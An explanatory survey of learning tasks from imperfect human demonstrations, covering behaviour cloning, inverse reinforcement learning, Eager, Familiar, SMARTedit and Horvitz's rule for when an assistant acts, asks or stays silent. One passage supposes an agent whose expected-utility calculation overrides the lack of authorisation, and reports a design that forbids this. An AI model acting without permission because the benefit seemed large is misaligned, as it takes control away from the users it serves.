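# Learning agent behaviour from demonstrations by imperfect human teachers

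## What teaching by demonstration is, and how teachers go wrong

In teaching by demonstration, a person teaches a machine a task by doing it while the machine records. The person might fill in a form, drive a car or guide a robot's arm, and a system turns the recorded performance, called a demonstration, into something that can do the task again. The method appeals because many people can do a job well but cannot write a program for it. Allen Cypher, in his introduction to the collection *Watch What I Do* (1993), argued that knowing how to perform a task on a computer should be enough to create a program for it. Roboticists have a similar motive. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues note that a teacher can often show a behaviour more easily than engineer it.

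Programming by demonstration is the branch of the field that began on desktop computers. It builds a reusable program by generalising from a user's recorded actions. In *A Programming by Demonstration Chronology*, Maulsby and Turransky identify the first such system as Pygmalion, which David Canfield Smith described in a 1975 Stanford report. They date the phrase to Gael Curry's work in 1978. In his foreword to *Watch What I Do*, Alan Kay traces the broader idea of programming by example further back, to Teitelman's PILOT.

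### What a recording holds and what it leaves out

A recording is a sequence of situations and actions. Researchers call the sequence from one attempt at a task, by a person or a machine, a trajectory, and write it as

τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T)

where s_t is the situation at step t and a_t is the action that followed. The situation might be a camera image or the contents of a screen, and the action a turn of the wheel or a click. Some recordings lack even the actions. A film of somebody tying a knot gives the positions of the hands and leaves out the forces.

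The sequence of actions does not include the person's goal, the reasons for each action or the alternatives the person passed over. In Cypher's example, a user selects the words "Re: meeting next week" in an email. The user may have wanted the subject line, the first four words of the subject, everything on the third line except its first word, any subject that begins with "Re:", or all subjects about that meeting. The mouse movement is the same in all five cases, and a program based on the wrong interpretation will fail on some later message. Myers, Smith and colleagues, who compiled the book's glossary, observe that the system does not normally receive a user's reasons for choosing an object.

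Choices between branches are even harder to demonstrate, because each recording follows only one branch and doesn't show how the user chose it. The hardest choices to demonstrate may be those based on what an object is not. Cypher, Kosbie and Maulsby point out in *Characterizing PBD Systems* that a user can hardly demonstrate picking an object because it is *not* red.

### A program, a policy or a goal

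The demonstrations, with any comments the teacher adds, define what counts as doing the task correctly. A system can learn a program, a policy or a goal from them. A program is an explicit procedure with steps, loops and conditions. A policy specifies which action to take in each situation, or the probability of taking each action. A goal is a standard for judging results, and it leaves the system to work out the actions.

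The most basic program is a macro, which replays recorded keystrokes and clicks. Cypher complained that macro recorders are too literal. A macro that selects cells A1 to A15 misses a new employee added in row 16, whereas a generalised program would select every row above the one labelled "Total". In the later collection *Your Wish is My Command*, Lieberman calls generalisation the central problem of the field.

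The simplest way to obtain a policy is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict the teacher's action in each recorded situation. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, a common training objective is to minimise

−Σ log π(a_t | s_t)

over all the recorded steps. The sum gets smaller as the policy assigns more probability to whatever the teacher did. No term in it measures whether the teacher's action was a good one.

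A person's goals are usually represented by a reward function r(s, a), which gives situations or actions a numerical score that reflects what the person wants. The quality of a policy is its expected total score, J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(s_t, a_t)], where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches by trial and error for a policy that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from the demonstrations and looks for a reward function that would explain them. One difficulty is that the standard methods assume the teacher acted at least approximately optimally. Another is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, so every method needs a further principle for choosing among the candidates.

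Osa and colleagues argue that the choice between cloning and inverse reinforcement learning depends on the task. For a four-legged robot, they argue, a learned score for stable footholds carries over to new terrain, unlike a copied pattern of footsteps. For handling objects, the features that matter to the reward are often hard to identify, so copying the motion is simpler.

### One expense claim

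Suppose an office worker records how to file a claim for a taxi fare. She clicks "Mileage" in the finance site's menu by accident, goes back, and clicks "Travel". She types in the amount. The site accepts photographs of receipts, but she learned the job when it accepted only PDFs, so she converts the photograph in another program and uploads the PDF. Before pressing "Submit", she looks at the date on the receipt, because the finance department refuses anything older than 90 days. The date is fine, so she submits the claim. The recording includes all her clicks, but it doesn't show that she checked the date.

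| In the recording | Literal replay | Cloned policy | Inferred goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amount typed | Repeats the same amount on every later claim | Copies the new amount only if it trained on enough different receipts | Enters the new amount, if the goal is a correct claim |
| The click on "Mileage" | Keeps it every time | Keeps it some of the time | Drops it, since it brings the claim no nearer |
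| The conversion to PDF | Keeps it | Keeps it | Drops it if the goal is "receipt attached"; keeps it if the goal is "PDF attached" |
| The check of the date | Loses it | Loses it | Loses it |

The entry for the cloned policy and the misclick comes from counting the worker's clicks. The worker was on the menu page twice, and clicked "Mileage" once and "Travel" once. A policy whose only input is the current screen will therefore make each click with probability one half, and will open the wrong form once per claim on average.

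Inferring a goal gives the cleanest result here, but only if the inferred goal is right, and one recording is not enough to tell whether the PDF was part of the goal. This approach also misses the date check. A system that infers the goal "claim submitted with receipt attached" will submit last year's receipts too. To teach the check, the worker would have to record a second case in which she sets an old receipt aside, or explain the check in words. Turvy, one of the experiments in *Watch What I Do*, allowed such explanations by accepting spoken-style remarks alongside the demonstration.

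### Six kinds of imperfect teaching

An imperfect teacher is a demonstrator whose actions differ from the best way of reaching their own goal. If the worker converted her receipts to PDF because her auditor insists on that format, the conversion would not be an imperfection, even though the recording would look the same.

The click on "Mileage" was a slip, an isolated unintended action. Cypher and colleagues report that most early systems in the 1993 collection required a demonstration without mistakes. They list some repairs: an undo command, software that finds and deletes both a mistake and its correction, or a history that the user can edit afterwards.

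The effects of low skill or inefficiency are more spread out across a demonstration. Someone steering a robot gripper towards a cup may reach it by a long, jerky path in which no single movement is the mistake. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which path length and jerk (abrupt change in acceleration) correlated with how well the trained policy performed, though only on fairly simple tasks. In 2018, Osa and colleagues listed detecting and removing unnecessary motion as an open problem in the field.

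A teacher may also act on false beliefs or missing knowledge. A clerk who believes that last year's £50 limit on dinners still applies will cut every £60 claim to £50, quickly and without slips. Systematic bias is a separate problem, because correcting the teacher's beliefs would not remove it. For example, a buyer may want the cheapest supplier, know that the list is alphabetical, and still keep choosing from the top. A system that assumed the buyer was pursuing his goals competently would infer that he prefers companies whose names come early in the alphabet.

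Teachers can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes drivers who follow different strategies in identical conditions. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy trained to minimise the squared error in steering angle will output the average angle and drive straight at the obstacle.

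In the sixth kind, the teacher never shows a case the program needs, which is a fault in the lesson more than in the performance. Cypher and colleagues describe a user who demonstrates how to make text bold and italic on a passage that is already bold. The user sensibly presses only "Italic", and the resulting program never makes anything bold. Cypher and colleagues connect this with the "felicity conditions" that Kurt van Lehn set out in 1983, which a teacher should meet for a pupil to learn. In Maulsby and Turransky's summary, the teacher should show all the steps, do them correctly, make invisible objects and relations visible, and introduce at most one new branch per lesson. Even an expert who does the steps correctly can break the other three conditions.

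Real recordings mix these kinds of error. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) describes human demonstrations as a blend of several distinct patterns with irregular noise. The paper compares its own method with several established ones, all trained on human play of a simulated moon landing, and the established ones appeared unable to learn from the data. The results average only three training runs and come from the inventors of the winning method, so they are better evidence that human data is hard to learn from than that the problem can be solved.

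### Why random and shared errors need different remedies

Suppose a hundred colleagues record the same expense claim. Five of them click "Mileage" by accident, and seventy convert the receipt to a PDF out of habit. A cloned policy with enough capacity will roughly reproduce these frequencies, giving the wrong menu item a probability of about 5% and the conversion 70%. If the system always takes the most likely action, it will avoid the misclick but convert the receipt every time.

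The same thing happens with numerical actions, such as a steering angle. We can write each teacher's action as a* + b + ε, where a* is the best action, b is an error that all the teachers share, and ε is a random error that differs each time and has standard deviation σ. The average over n independent demonstrations is a* + b plus a random error with standard deviation σ/√n. Collecting 100 times as many demonstrations makes this random error ten times smaller but does not change b.

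Collecting more demonstrations can therefore reduce the effect of random errors, but this is a lot of work for a person who wanted to record a task once. Screening out poor demonstrations is an alternative, but it often takes too much human effort to be practical, according to *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023). Correcting errors that teachers share requires information that agreement among them cannot provide, such as a check on results, a correction from someone who knows better, a comment from the teacher, or an explicit model of how people with a certain bias behave.

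Some errors fall between these two cases because they follow a pattern but are more common in some teachers than in others. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, use this difference. They treat each teacher's recorded steps as a mixture of one good policy and one poor policy, with an unknown share α of good steps that varies from teacher to teacher. They then train a classifier to guess which teacher produced each step. If two teachers have equally long recordings, with α = 0.9 for the first and α = 0.1 for the second, a step that only the good policy would produce has a 0.9 probability of coming from the first teacher. For a step that only the poor policy would produce, that probability is 0.1. The classifier's guesses therefore separate good steps from poor ones without anyone labelling them. If both teachers had α = 0.5, both probabilities would be 0.5 and the guesses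 would not separate the steps.

An outside expert also has to judge at least one step to settle which group is good and which is bad, because the recordings would be the same if the two policies swapped names and the first teacher were the bad one. With that judgement, Pan and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on simulated control tasks, even when the share of good steps ranged from only 5% to 15% across the teachers. Their method still needs teachers who differ, because comparing the hundred colleagues would not expose the habit of converting receipts if they all did it every time.

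### When the demonstrations run out

More data and better weighting cannot supply a case that no teacher has shown. In 1975, Pygmalion dealt with missing cases by stopping and handing control back to the user. Smith's later chapter on Pygmalion explains how a user taught it the factorial function by working out the factorial of 6 on the screen. The user recorded the steps for a number other than 1, which include taking the factorial of the next number down. Pygmalion reused those steps for 5, 4, 3 and 2 until it reached 1, for which it had no instructions. It then stopped, and the user typed in the answer while the recording continued. This makes Pygmalion an early mixed-initiative system, in which either the person or the machine may start, propose or take over a step. Eager, the 1991 assistant, is another. Smith conceded that Pygmalion still relied on the user to choose good examples, both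 typical ones and boundary cases.

Pygmalion could hand back control because the missing branch was blank. A cloned policy, by contrast, outputs an action for every situation, including those unlike anything in its training data. Unless its designers add some test of familiarity, nothing signals that the teacher's guidance has ended. Distribution shift is a difference between the training situations and those the learner meets in use. It can grow through compounding error, in which one mistake leads the learner into unfamiliar situations where it makes more. Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation Learning*, found that most agents trained by imitation performed well only in environments specific to their task.

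The difficulty is greatest in an open environment, where nobody can list every situation in advance and some actions cannot be undone. A finance site is a modest example. Its owners may add a question that is in none of the hundred recordings, and a claim submitted with the wrong answer may be paid before anyone checks it.

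## Eager: a program that noticed repetition and offered to finish the job

Unlike Pygmalion, which users had to teach deliberately, Eager ran in the background while a person worked. Allen Cypher built it at Apple to search the person's actions for repetition and offer to complete the remaining repetitions. In *Eager*, Cypher (1991) had in mind chores such as pasting a weekly meeting into every Monday of a calendar.

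Eager worked inside HyperCard, an Apple program that stored text, pictures and buttons on "cards" and grouped the cards into "stacks".

### From two rounds to a program

In a later chapter, also titled *Eager*, Cypher follows a user who wants a numbered list of the subjects of a stack of messages. She copies the subject of the first message, goes to the card that holds her list, types "1. " and pastes. She does the same for the second message, typing "2. " instead. When she moves to the third message, Eager displays an icon and turns the third subject green, predicting that she will select it next. She copies it and returns to the list, where Eager shows its prediction that she will type "3. " and then paste. By the fourth message she is satisfied that Eager has the pattern right, so she clicks the icon and chooses "Finish The Task". Eager writes a program only after she does this, using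 HyperCard's scripting language, and runs it through to the last message.

HyperCard reported each action to Eager as a command on a named object, such as "copy words 2 through 3 of line 1", whereas a macro recorder would have stored a mouse position. For every new action, Eager searched the history for a similar one. Two actions counted as similar if they used the same kind of command and their objects fitted a regular pattern, such as card 2 and card 3. Eager treated the later action as the start of the second round, and everything from the earlier action up to that point as the first round. The icon appeared if each action after that matched its counterpart in the first round.

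The subjects in the example had different lengths. The user copied words 2 to 3 of the line in the first message ("Trial info") and words 2 to 5 in the second ("Some more good ideas"). HyperCard also reported that the first line had three words and the second had five, so Eager could form the rule "from the second word to the last".

Eager had a set of such patterns: constants, consecutive numbers, alphabetical order, days of the week and roman numerals. It also allowed for imprecise placement, since people who line up buttons by eye miss by a few pixels. For example, it would treat the positions 50, 72 and 91 as the sequence 20i + 30 with a tolerance of 2.

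Cypher designed the green highlighting to avoid explaining an abstract rule to someone who doesn't program. If a user had selected button 1 and then button 2, Eager would turn button 3 green. The user confirmed the guess by taking the action Eager had predicted. Any other action rejected the guess, and Eager revised its program to fit. Eager never asked the user for information, whereas Metamouse, an earlier system for a drawing program, required the user to mark the start of an example, answer questions about how to generalise, and approve or reject each action.

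However, highlighting the next action does not show the user where the loop will stop. Cypher imagined a user who expects a system to delete every document in the current folder, when it will actually delete every document on the disk. So he made Eager stop at the end of the first container it was working through, such as the current stack.

### What seven first-time users made of it

Cypher reports a test in which seven people each did three repetitive tasks without being told anything about Eager. They completed 17 of the 21 tasks correctly, by hand or with its help, and Eager detected the pattern in all 17. Three people clicked the icon as soon as it appeared, and three others clicked it after doing several more steps by hand. "It's almost as if it's suspecting what I want to do," one remarked. The seventh did everything by hand.

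Cypher was most struck that all the subjects were uncomfortable giving up control when Eager took over (presumably the six who clicked, since it never took over from the seventh). In response, he made Eager save a copy of any stack it was about to modify and added a stepping mode that paused for confirmation before each action. He also delayed the icon until the user had finished two rounds, or three if the pattern was very simple, because Eager had sometimes appeared after detecting a trivial pattern.

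The three people who clicked at once are more worrying than the uneasy ones, because Eager relied on users to check its predictions against their own next steps, and these three let it run without checking. Cypher noticed this and planned a field study to find out whether experienced users would do the same. He also wanted the study to measure how often people's ordinary work contains tasks that Eager can automate. The laboratory test could not measure that because the experimenters had chosen repetitive tasks.

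### Rounds that vary or contain mistakes

People rarely do a task in exactly the same way twice, and Eager allowed for one kind of variation, accepting any route between cards that ended at the right one. It required exact matches only on major commands such as cutting, pasting and typing. Eager still found the pattern when one subject reached the end of a stack with the "Next" button in early rounds and with the "Last" command in a later one, and when others overshot the card they wanted and backed up.

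A mistake in a major command, however, could keep Eager from detecting the repetition. If the user in the example had pasted the second subject into the wrong field, the two rounds would no longer have matched, and Eager would have treated her work as not repetitive. Gordon Paynter and Ian Witten, who later built a successor called Familiar, say in *Domain-Independent Programming by Demonstration in Existing Applications* that Eager did not tolerate mistakes in demonstrations. That is fair for major commands but too harsh for navigation. A user whose rounds did not match lost only the offer of help.

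Eager would include in its program any mistake that the user makes in every round, like the habit of converting receipts in the expense claim. If she always forgot to copy the last word of a subject, the green highlighting would show exactly what she was about to do, so she would have no reason to object.

Eager also could not detect tasks with a condition in them ("copy the subject only if the message is urgent"), loops inside loops, or repetitions spread over time, such as inserting the date at the top of every new letter. It missed tasks in which some steps depend on the user's judgement, such as Cypher's example of deleting the names of people who are no longer friends. He defended these limits on the grounds that when an action fails to match, the cause might be a branch, a private judgement or the absence of a pattern, and a system that considered every possibility would have far more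 interpretations to choose between. He attributed Eager's success partly to the limited range of tasks it attempted.

### Familiar: the same idea in ordinary software

Eager needed a specially modified HyperCard, while Familiar used AppleScript, the Macintosh's standard scripting language, to watch and control ordinary programs such as the file manager and Microsoft Excel. Familiar could also use several programs in one task.

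To use Familiar, the user began by choosing "Begin Recording" from a menu. After she had done a couple of rounds of the task, Familiar listed the actions it predicted for the next one, as commands such as "select file 'apple'". She could run one round or type in a number of rounds. She could also ask for an explanation of a prediction or swap it for another. Familiar could handle more noise than Eager. In one recording, a person converting image files also moved a window aside to see better, and Familiar still identified the six actions that made up each round.

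Familiar could also learn some choices that depended on the data. In one of Paynter and Witten's demonstrations, a user sorted word-processor documents and spreadsheets into separate folders. Familiar at first predicted that she would create a new "spreadsheets" folder every time. She rejected this prediction, and after she moved a few more files, Familiar found that the destination depended on the type of file. She asked for 1,000 rounds, but Familiar stopped after 135 because there were no files left.

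*Automating iterative tasks with programming by demonstration* (Paynter, 2000) describes an August 1998 test of an early version of Familiar with ten volunteers. All were students or recent graduates in their twenties, and they followed a tutorial on Familiar during the session. They had to copy a printed calendar into a spreadsheet and to download, convert and return a batch of images.

For part of the test, Paynter barred multiple selection, the usual shortcut of selecting many cells or files at once and giving them a single command. Everyone who attempted the tasks under this rule (nine for the calendar, ten for the images) chose to use Familiar, and Paynter concluded that ordinary users can program by demonstration. When he lifted the rule, they mostly went back to multiple selection. All eight who did the calendar task, or described how they would do it, chose multiple selection. Three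 also tried Familiar, and one of them gave up on it. With the images, all nine used Familiar, but only because no other tool could automate the "Save as" command. Outside that command and the steps next to it, they used Familiar for one subtask and multiple selection for 19. They seemed to prefer multiple selection because it was fast and simple, they already knew it, and it stopped when the data ran out.

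One man who wanted to upload every file once accepted a wrong prediction and created a program that uploaded the same file sixty times. He was in a hurry, did not understand the commands on the screen, and trusted the system. He made the same mistake in the next version of the task and never found out. Paynter still counts him as able to use Familiar, based on his other subtasks, which seems generous.

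None of Paynter's subjects reported the loss of control that had troubled Eager's users. Paynter suggests this is because his subjects had decided for themselves to hand over a tedious job, whereas Eager offered help without being asked. This is plausible, but the tutorial may also have helped, and the two tests differed in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

### When to act, ask or stay silent

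Eager and Familiar both waited for a click before doing any work. By contrast, Cypher mentions that Barbara Staudt Lerner's Lantern customised a user's software without asking, and abandoned a change if it detected the user undoing it. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gave a rule for choosing between these approaches case by case.

His example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read each email as the user opened it. It estimated the probability p that the user would want to make an appointment, using a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages. It then had three options. It could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in the appointment. Each option has one value, or utility, if the user has the goal and another if not. The expected utility of an option is

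EU(option) = p × u(option, goal) + (1 − p) × u(option, no goal)

and the system should choose the option with the highest result.

Suppose that acting is worth +10 if the guess is right and −15 if it is wrong. Asking is worth +8 if the guess is right, slightly less than acting because the user has to answer, and −1 if it is wrong. Silence is worth 0 either way. Then

EU(act) = 10p − 15(1 − p) = 25p − 15

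EU(ask) = 8p − (1 − p) = 9p − 1

EU(silence) = 0

Asking is better than staying silent when 9p − 1 > 0, which means p is above 1/9, or about 0.11. Acting is better than asking when 25p − 15 > 9p − 1, which means p is above 14/16, or 0.875.

| Probability that the guess is right | Act | Ask | Stay silent | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −13.75 | −0.55 | 0 | Stay silent |
| 0.50 | −2.50 | 3.50 | 0 | Ask |
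| 0.80 | 5.00 | 6.20 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 8.75 | 7.55 | 0 | Act |

At 0.80, acting is better than doing nothing, but asking is better still. If the program could not ask, it should act on anything above 0.6.

The thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating and the penalty for a needless question is 4 instead of 1, the program should ask only above a probability of one third. If the penalty for a wrong action is L and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold for acting unasked is (L − 1)/(L + 1). For a mistake with a penalty of 1,000, such as permanently deleting files, the threshold is 0.998.

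By the same reasoning, a program can guess more freely when its questions take little effort to deal with. Eager computed no probabilities, but its icon worked as a question that a busy person could ignore. If ignoring a wrong offer carries a penalty of only 0.1, the probability threshold for making an offer falls to about 0.01.

Horvitz also found that people spent longer on long messages before they wanted help with scheduling, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. When it could not work out a particular day, it opened the whole week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz describes these design choices in detail but reports no trial of whether the rule served people better than a plain button would have. The rule also needs sensible values for p and the utilities. LookOut came with default utilities, and users could change them or set the two thresholds directly.

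*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes Gumbo, an assistant that watches the user's screen and has a language model estimate the probability, benefits and costs for each suggestion. Too many suggestions still got through, because Horvitz's rule treats each one separately, even though a tenth suggestion in the same minute is worth less than the first. Gumbo's designers therefore limited it to one a minute. They also let it do harmless work in advance, so it might look for places to hire a suit before a wedding but would not order one.

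Under an expected-utility rule, a large enough benefit can also outweigh almost any objection, including that nobody authorised the action. For this reason, *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which extends Horvitz's approach to AI agents, makes authorisation a hard limit. If the agent does not know whether it has permission to change something outside itself, it cannot make the change, however high the expected utility, but it may ask for permission.

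### Why these systems did not spread

Seventeen years after Eager, Lau (2008), in *Why PBD Systems Fail*, wrote that no programming-by-demonstration technology had achieved widespread adoption. Tessa Lau worked at IBM, and she drew on three systems that she had helped to build. SMARTedit was a text editor that learned repetitive edits. Sheepdog learned to repair the settings of Windows computers from recordings of experts doing so. CoScripter, on which Cypher also worked, recorded tasks on websites as scripts that people could share. Lau called usability a critical barrier, and offered five guidelines:

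- Detect failure and fail gracefully. CoScripter could take a wrong step halfway through a task, carry on, and report success. Few users watched closely enough to notice.
- Make the system easy to correct. The only remedy for a wrong prediction in Sheepdog was to record another demonstration and retrain it.
- Encourage trust by presenting a model that users can understand. CoScripter's scripts were lists of steps in plain English. Nobody could read Sheepdog's model, and administrators feared that a procedure they sent to a client might wipe the client's disk.
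- Enable partial automation. Early versions of Sheepdog failed if an instant message popped up in the middle of a task.
- Consider the perceived value of automation. Several CoScripter users complained that finding the right script took longer than doing the job by hand.

Lau adds that 99% accuracy may not be enough if the remaining 1% can be destructive. Under Horvitz's rule, if p = 0.99 and a mistake is worth −1,000, acting is worth −0.1 and asking is worth about 7.9, so asking is better.

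Her evidence comes from user studies and informal feedback on her own systems. She gives no figures and doesn't compare her systems with a similar one that became widely used. Her evidence shows what annoyed people, but not that this was the main reason the systems weren't widely adopted.

### Was the inference too weak?

A rival explanation is that the systems guessed badly, and that a better interface would not have fixed this. Lau partly concedes the point, calling the problem "extremely difficult" because users will give only a handful of examples and a system must choose from an infinite space of possible programs. McDaniel, who built a demonstration system called Gamut, describes machine learning as "temperamental, unreliable, and, to the untrained user, mysterious". Some of Lau's own complaints are about inference. A system that interpreted CoScripter's instructions correctly would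 not have gone wrong halfway through a task.

Paynter's thesis has the best evidence on this question. He collected 17 iterative tasks from interviews, earlier research, existing software and his own experience. He then worked out which tasks Familiar could automate, which it could automate if other programs cooperated better, and which a perfect learner could automate.

| | Familiar's inference | Perfect inference |
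|---|---|---|
| Applications of the time | 5 of 17 tasks | 10 of 17 tasks |
| Ideal applications | 7 of 17 tasks | 17 of 17 tasks |

Better inference alone would have doubled the number of tasks Familiar could handle, while better applications alone would have added two. Five of the tasks needed both improvements. Weak inference therefore limited Familiar, at least on this list. Paynter gathered the tasks informally and warns that they may not represent everyday work.

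The table also supports a third explanation, which Paynter and Witten favour, that the surrounding software did not give these systems enough access. One of the two tasks that Familiar could learn but not perform was making a numbered list of email subjects, the task in Cypher's example. The mail programs available for the Macintosh did not record the necessary actions. Cypher had avoided this problem by having HyperCard modified, which took 5,000 lines of code.

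But people may not use a system even when it can do the task. The calendar task was one of five that Familiar could already automate, yet all eight people with a free choice used multiple selection instead. Better inference might have persuaded some of them to use Familiar, since a few complained that it was slow to adjust when a pattern changed. They also complained that they could not see where it would stop, which is an interface problem. Weak inference and uncooperative software limited what these systems could do, but Lau's explanation better accounts for why people didn't use them for tasks the systems could handle.

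### Unasked help since 2025

Current AI models make it possible to test the rival explanation again, because they can infer much more from less evidence and need little cooperation from other software. *The Invisible Mentor* (2025) presents a system that works from screen recordings alone. One model reconstructs what a person did in Excel, and another detects problems such as repetitive edits and recommends a quicker method. Participants found its suggestions more helpful and better tailored than those of an assistant they had to prompt. The system closely resembles Eager, but it gives its advice after the task, so it doesn't interrupt the work.

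Deciding whether to interrupt the user remains hard. *Deep Personalization* (2026), which concerns a desktop assistant that watches the screen, separates this decision from observation when labelling recordings. A model first describes what is happening, including repeated actions and signs that the user is stuck, under instructions not to judge whether to help. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) tested 23 combinations of AI model and supporting software in a simulation lasting several days, and found shortcomings in how current agents offer help unasked.

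Studies with programmers give some idea of how people respond to unrequested help. *Assistance or Disruption* (2025) counted 398 times an assistant intervened without being asked. Users engaged with it 53.3% of the time, ignored or missed it 34.7% of the time, and were disrupted 12.1% of the time. Timing mattered a great deal. Users engaged 73.1% of the time after a change to several lines of code, but intervening at the end of every block of code was too frequent, and users ignored about half of those signals.

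Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professional developers for five days in their normal work. The researchers' AI assistant made 229 offers to improve code, at several points in the developers' work. Developers took up 52% of the offers that came just after they committed code (saved a finished piece of work to the project's history). They dismissed 62% of those that came in the middle of a task, such as just after they declined an edit by the AI.

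If weak inference had been the only obstacle, timing should have mattered much less than it did. But the comparison isn't clean, because a developer who has just rejected an AI's edit has a reason besides the interruption to dismiss its next suggestion. The assistant was also part of a JetBrains product and was tested by a team that included JetBrains staff, and five days is too short to show whether people would keep it switched on. The programmers in both studies were responding to advice about their code. Neither study measured whether people would let an assistant take over a repetitive job, the step that made Cypher's subjects uneasy.

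## SMARTedit and CHINLE: inferring a program when the user makes mistakes

Familiar kept one interpretation of the user's actions at a time, so when a new action contradicted it, Familiar had to discard it and start again. SMARTedit, the text editor that Tessa Lau helped build, kept every interpretation that still fitted the user's actions. Lau, Wolfman and colleagues (2001), in *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra*, call this set a version space. They took the idea from Mitchell, who had used it to learn yes-or-no classifications, and extended it to programs that change a document.

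Suppose H is the set of all programs a system can represent, and D is the list of demonstrated actions. Each action is a pair (i, o), where i is the state of the document before the action and o is the state afterwards. The version space is

VS = {h ∈ H : h(i) = o for every (i, o) in D}

A program stays in the space only if it reproduces every recorded change exactly. New demonstrations can remove programs but never bring one back. This lets SMARTedit learn quickly from a careful user, but one mistake can remove the program the user wanted.

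SMARTedit compares states and ignores the keystrokes between them. If the user overshoots a word and moves back, or types a wrong letter and deletes it, the final state is the same as if she had made no mistake. Clumsiness within an action and slips she corrects at once therefore do no harm. The order of the actions still matters, as do uncorrected slips.

### Numbering a shopping list

Lau and colleagues use the example of a user who wants to number a shopping list of apples, flour, butter, milk and strawberries. She puts the cursor at the start of the first line, types "1. " and moves to the start of the next line. Many different instructions would have produced the same two changes. The table lists some of them and shows which still fit after she numbers the second item.

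| Candidate instruction | Fits "1. apples"? | Also fits "2. flour"? |
|---|---|---|
| Type "1. " | Yes | No |
| Type the row number, then ". " | Yes | Yes |
| Type the number of the round, then ". " | Yes | Yes |
| Move to row 2, column 1 | Yes | No |
| Move to row 2, three columns to the left | Yes | No |
| Move to the next row, column 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Move to the next row, three columns to the left | Yes | Yes |
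| Move forward seven characters | Yes | No |
| Move to just before the next "f" | Yes | No |
| Move to just after the next line break | Yes | Yes |

A program needs one typing instruction and one moving instruction. After the first item, the three typing candidates and seven moving candidates make 21 programs. After the second, two typing and three moving candidates are left, which make six.

All six would type "3. " in front of "butter" and then go to the start of the fourth line, so it does not yet matter which is right. In a longer list their results would differ at the tenth item, because "10. " has four characters and moving three columns left would leave the cursor one column short.

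Now suppose the user types "4. " in front of "butter" and doesn't notice. The row number and the round number are both 3, so neither typing candidate fits. The space now holds 0 × 3 = 0 programs. Her cursor movements were correct all three times, but SMARTedit cannot use them without a typing instruction.

An empty version space at least shows that something is wrong. If she had instead typed "1. " again before "flour", SMARTedit would have eliminated the two good candidates, kept the instruction to type "1. " every time, and offered to number every item 1.

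### Building large spaces from small ones

Nobody could list every possible editing program in advance, so Lau and colleagues define small spaces, such as "move to row C" for any number C, and combine them using three operations that they call version space algebra.

A union combines version spaces that explain the same change in different ways. For example, "move to row 2" and "move to the next row" come from different small spaces, and the union of those spaces covers the ways of choosing a row. In symbols, VS(H₁, D) ∪ VS(H₂, D) = VS(H₁ ∪ H₂, D).

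A join combines two spaces whose parts a program needs together, such as a row and a column, or typing and then moving. Its members are the pairs ⟨h₁, h₂⟩, one part from each space, that together fit the demonstrations. Joining the spaces of actions for all the steps gives the space of whole programs.

A transform converts the inputs and outputs of one space into those of another. It can turn the arithmetic function f(x) = x + 1 into "move to the next row" or "type the number after this one", so designers can reuse the same small space in several places. *Version Space Algebra and its Application to Programming by Demonstration*, an earlier paper by Lau, Domingos and Weld, also defined an intersection, but the team later left it out because they had found no use for it.

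The join saves a lot of memory when its parts are independent, meaning that any surviving typing instruction can be paired with any surviving moving instruction. SMARTedit then stores the two lists separately. In the shopping example, it stores 10 instructions instead of 21 programs. For a program with ten steps and 100 candidates for each step, it stores 1,000 instructions instead of 100¹⁰ programs.

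SMARTedit needs another shortcut for search instructions, because a user who moves to a word might be looking for its first letter, its first two letters, or any longer piece of the text that follows. SMARTedit stores only the longest and shortest strings that still fit. A new example trims the longest string to the part shared by the text at both places. If the user passed an earlier occurrence of a short string without stopping, SMARTedit drops that string.

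### Ranking and voting

After one demonstration the space still contains many wrong programs, so SMARTedit has to choose which to try first. Its designers gave each kind of instruction a starting probability. They rated searching for text as more likely than moving to a fixed row and column, and five-character search strings as the most likely.

To predict the next state, SMARTedit runs the surviving programs on the current document and adds up the probabilities of those that agree:

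P(o) = Σ P(h), over all programs h for which h(i) = o

The earlier paper treats these sums as votes. If the six numbering programs were equally probable, four would vote for the correct cursor position after the tenth item and two for the wrong one, so the correct position would have a probability of 2/3 and win.

Lau and colleagues show how the ranking can go wrong. A user deletes one comment from the code of a web page, and the word before the comment happens to be "sample". On the next round, SMARTedit predicts with 36% probability that she will move to just after "ample" in the word "example". She presses a button for another guess, and SMARTedit correctly suggests the start of the next comment, with 26% probability. "Ample" ranked first because it has five characters, while the mark that opens a comment has four. SMARTedit treats her correction as a second example, which rules out the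 "ample" program. On the third comment, it makes the right prediction with 93% probability.

With this arrangement, a wrong guess does little harm if the user notices it. If she mistakenly accepts it, SMARTedit treats the guess as something she demonstrated and may discard the right program.

### How many examples it needed

Lau and colleagues tested SMARTedit on 30 repetitive editing tasks, such as reordering columns, converting addresses into mailing labels and reformatting bibliographies. They trained it on the first round of each task and checked whether it could do all the remaining rounds. If it failed, they added another round to the training and tried again.

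| Rounds needed | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 to 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 19 | 1 |

Numbering a list of fruit was one of the nine tasks that needed a single round. The instruction to type "1. " still fits after that round, so SMARTedit succeeded on this task because of its ranking, not because it had eliminated the alternative.

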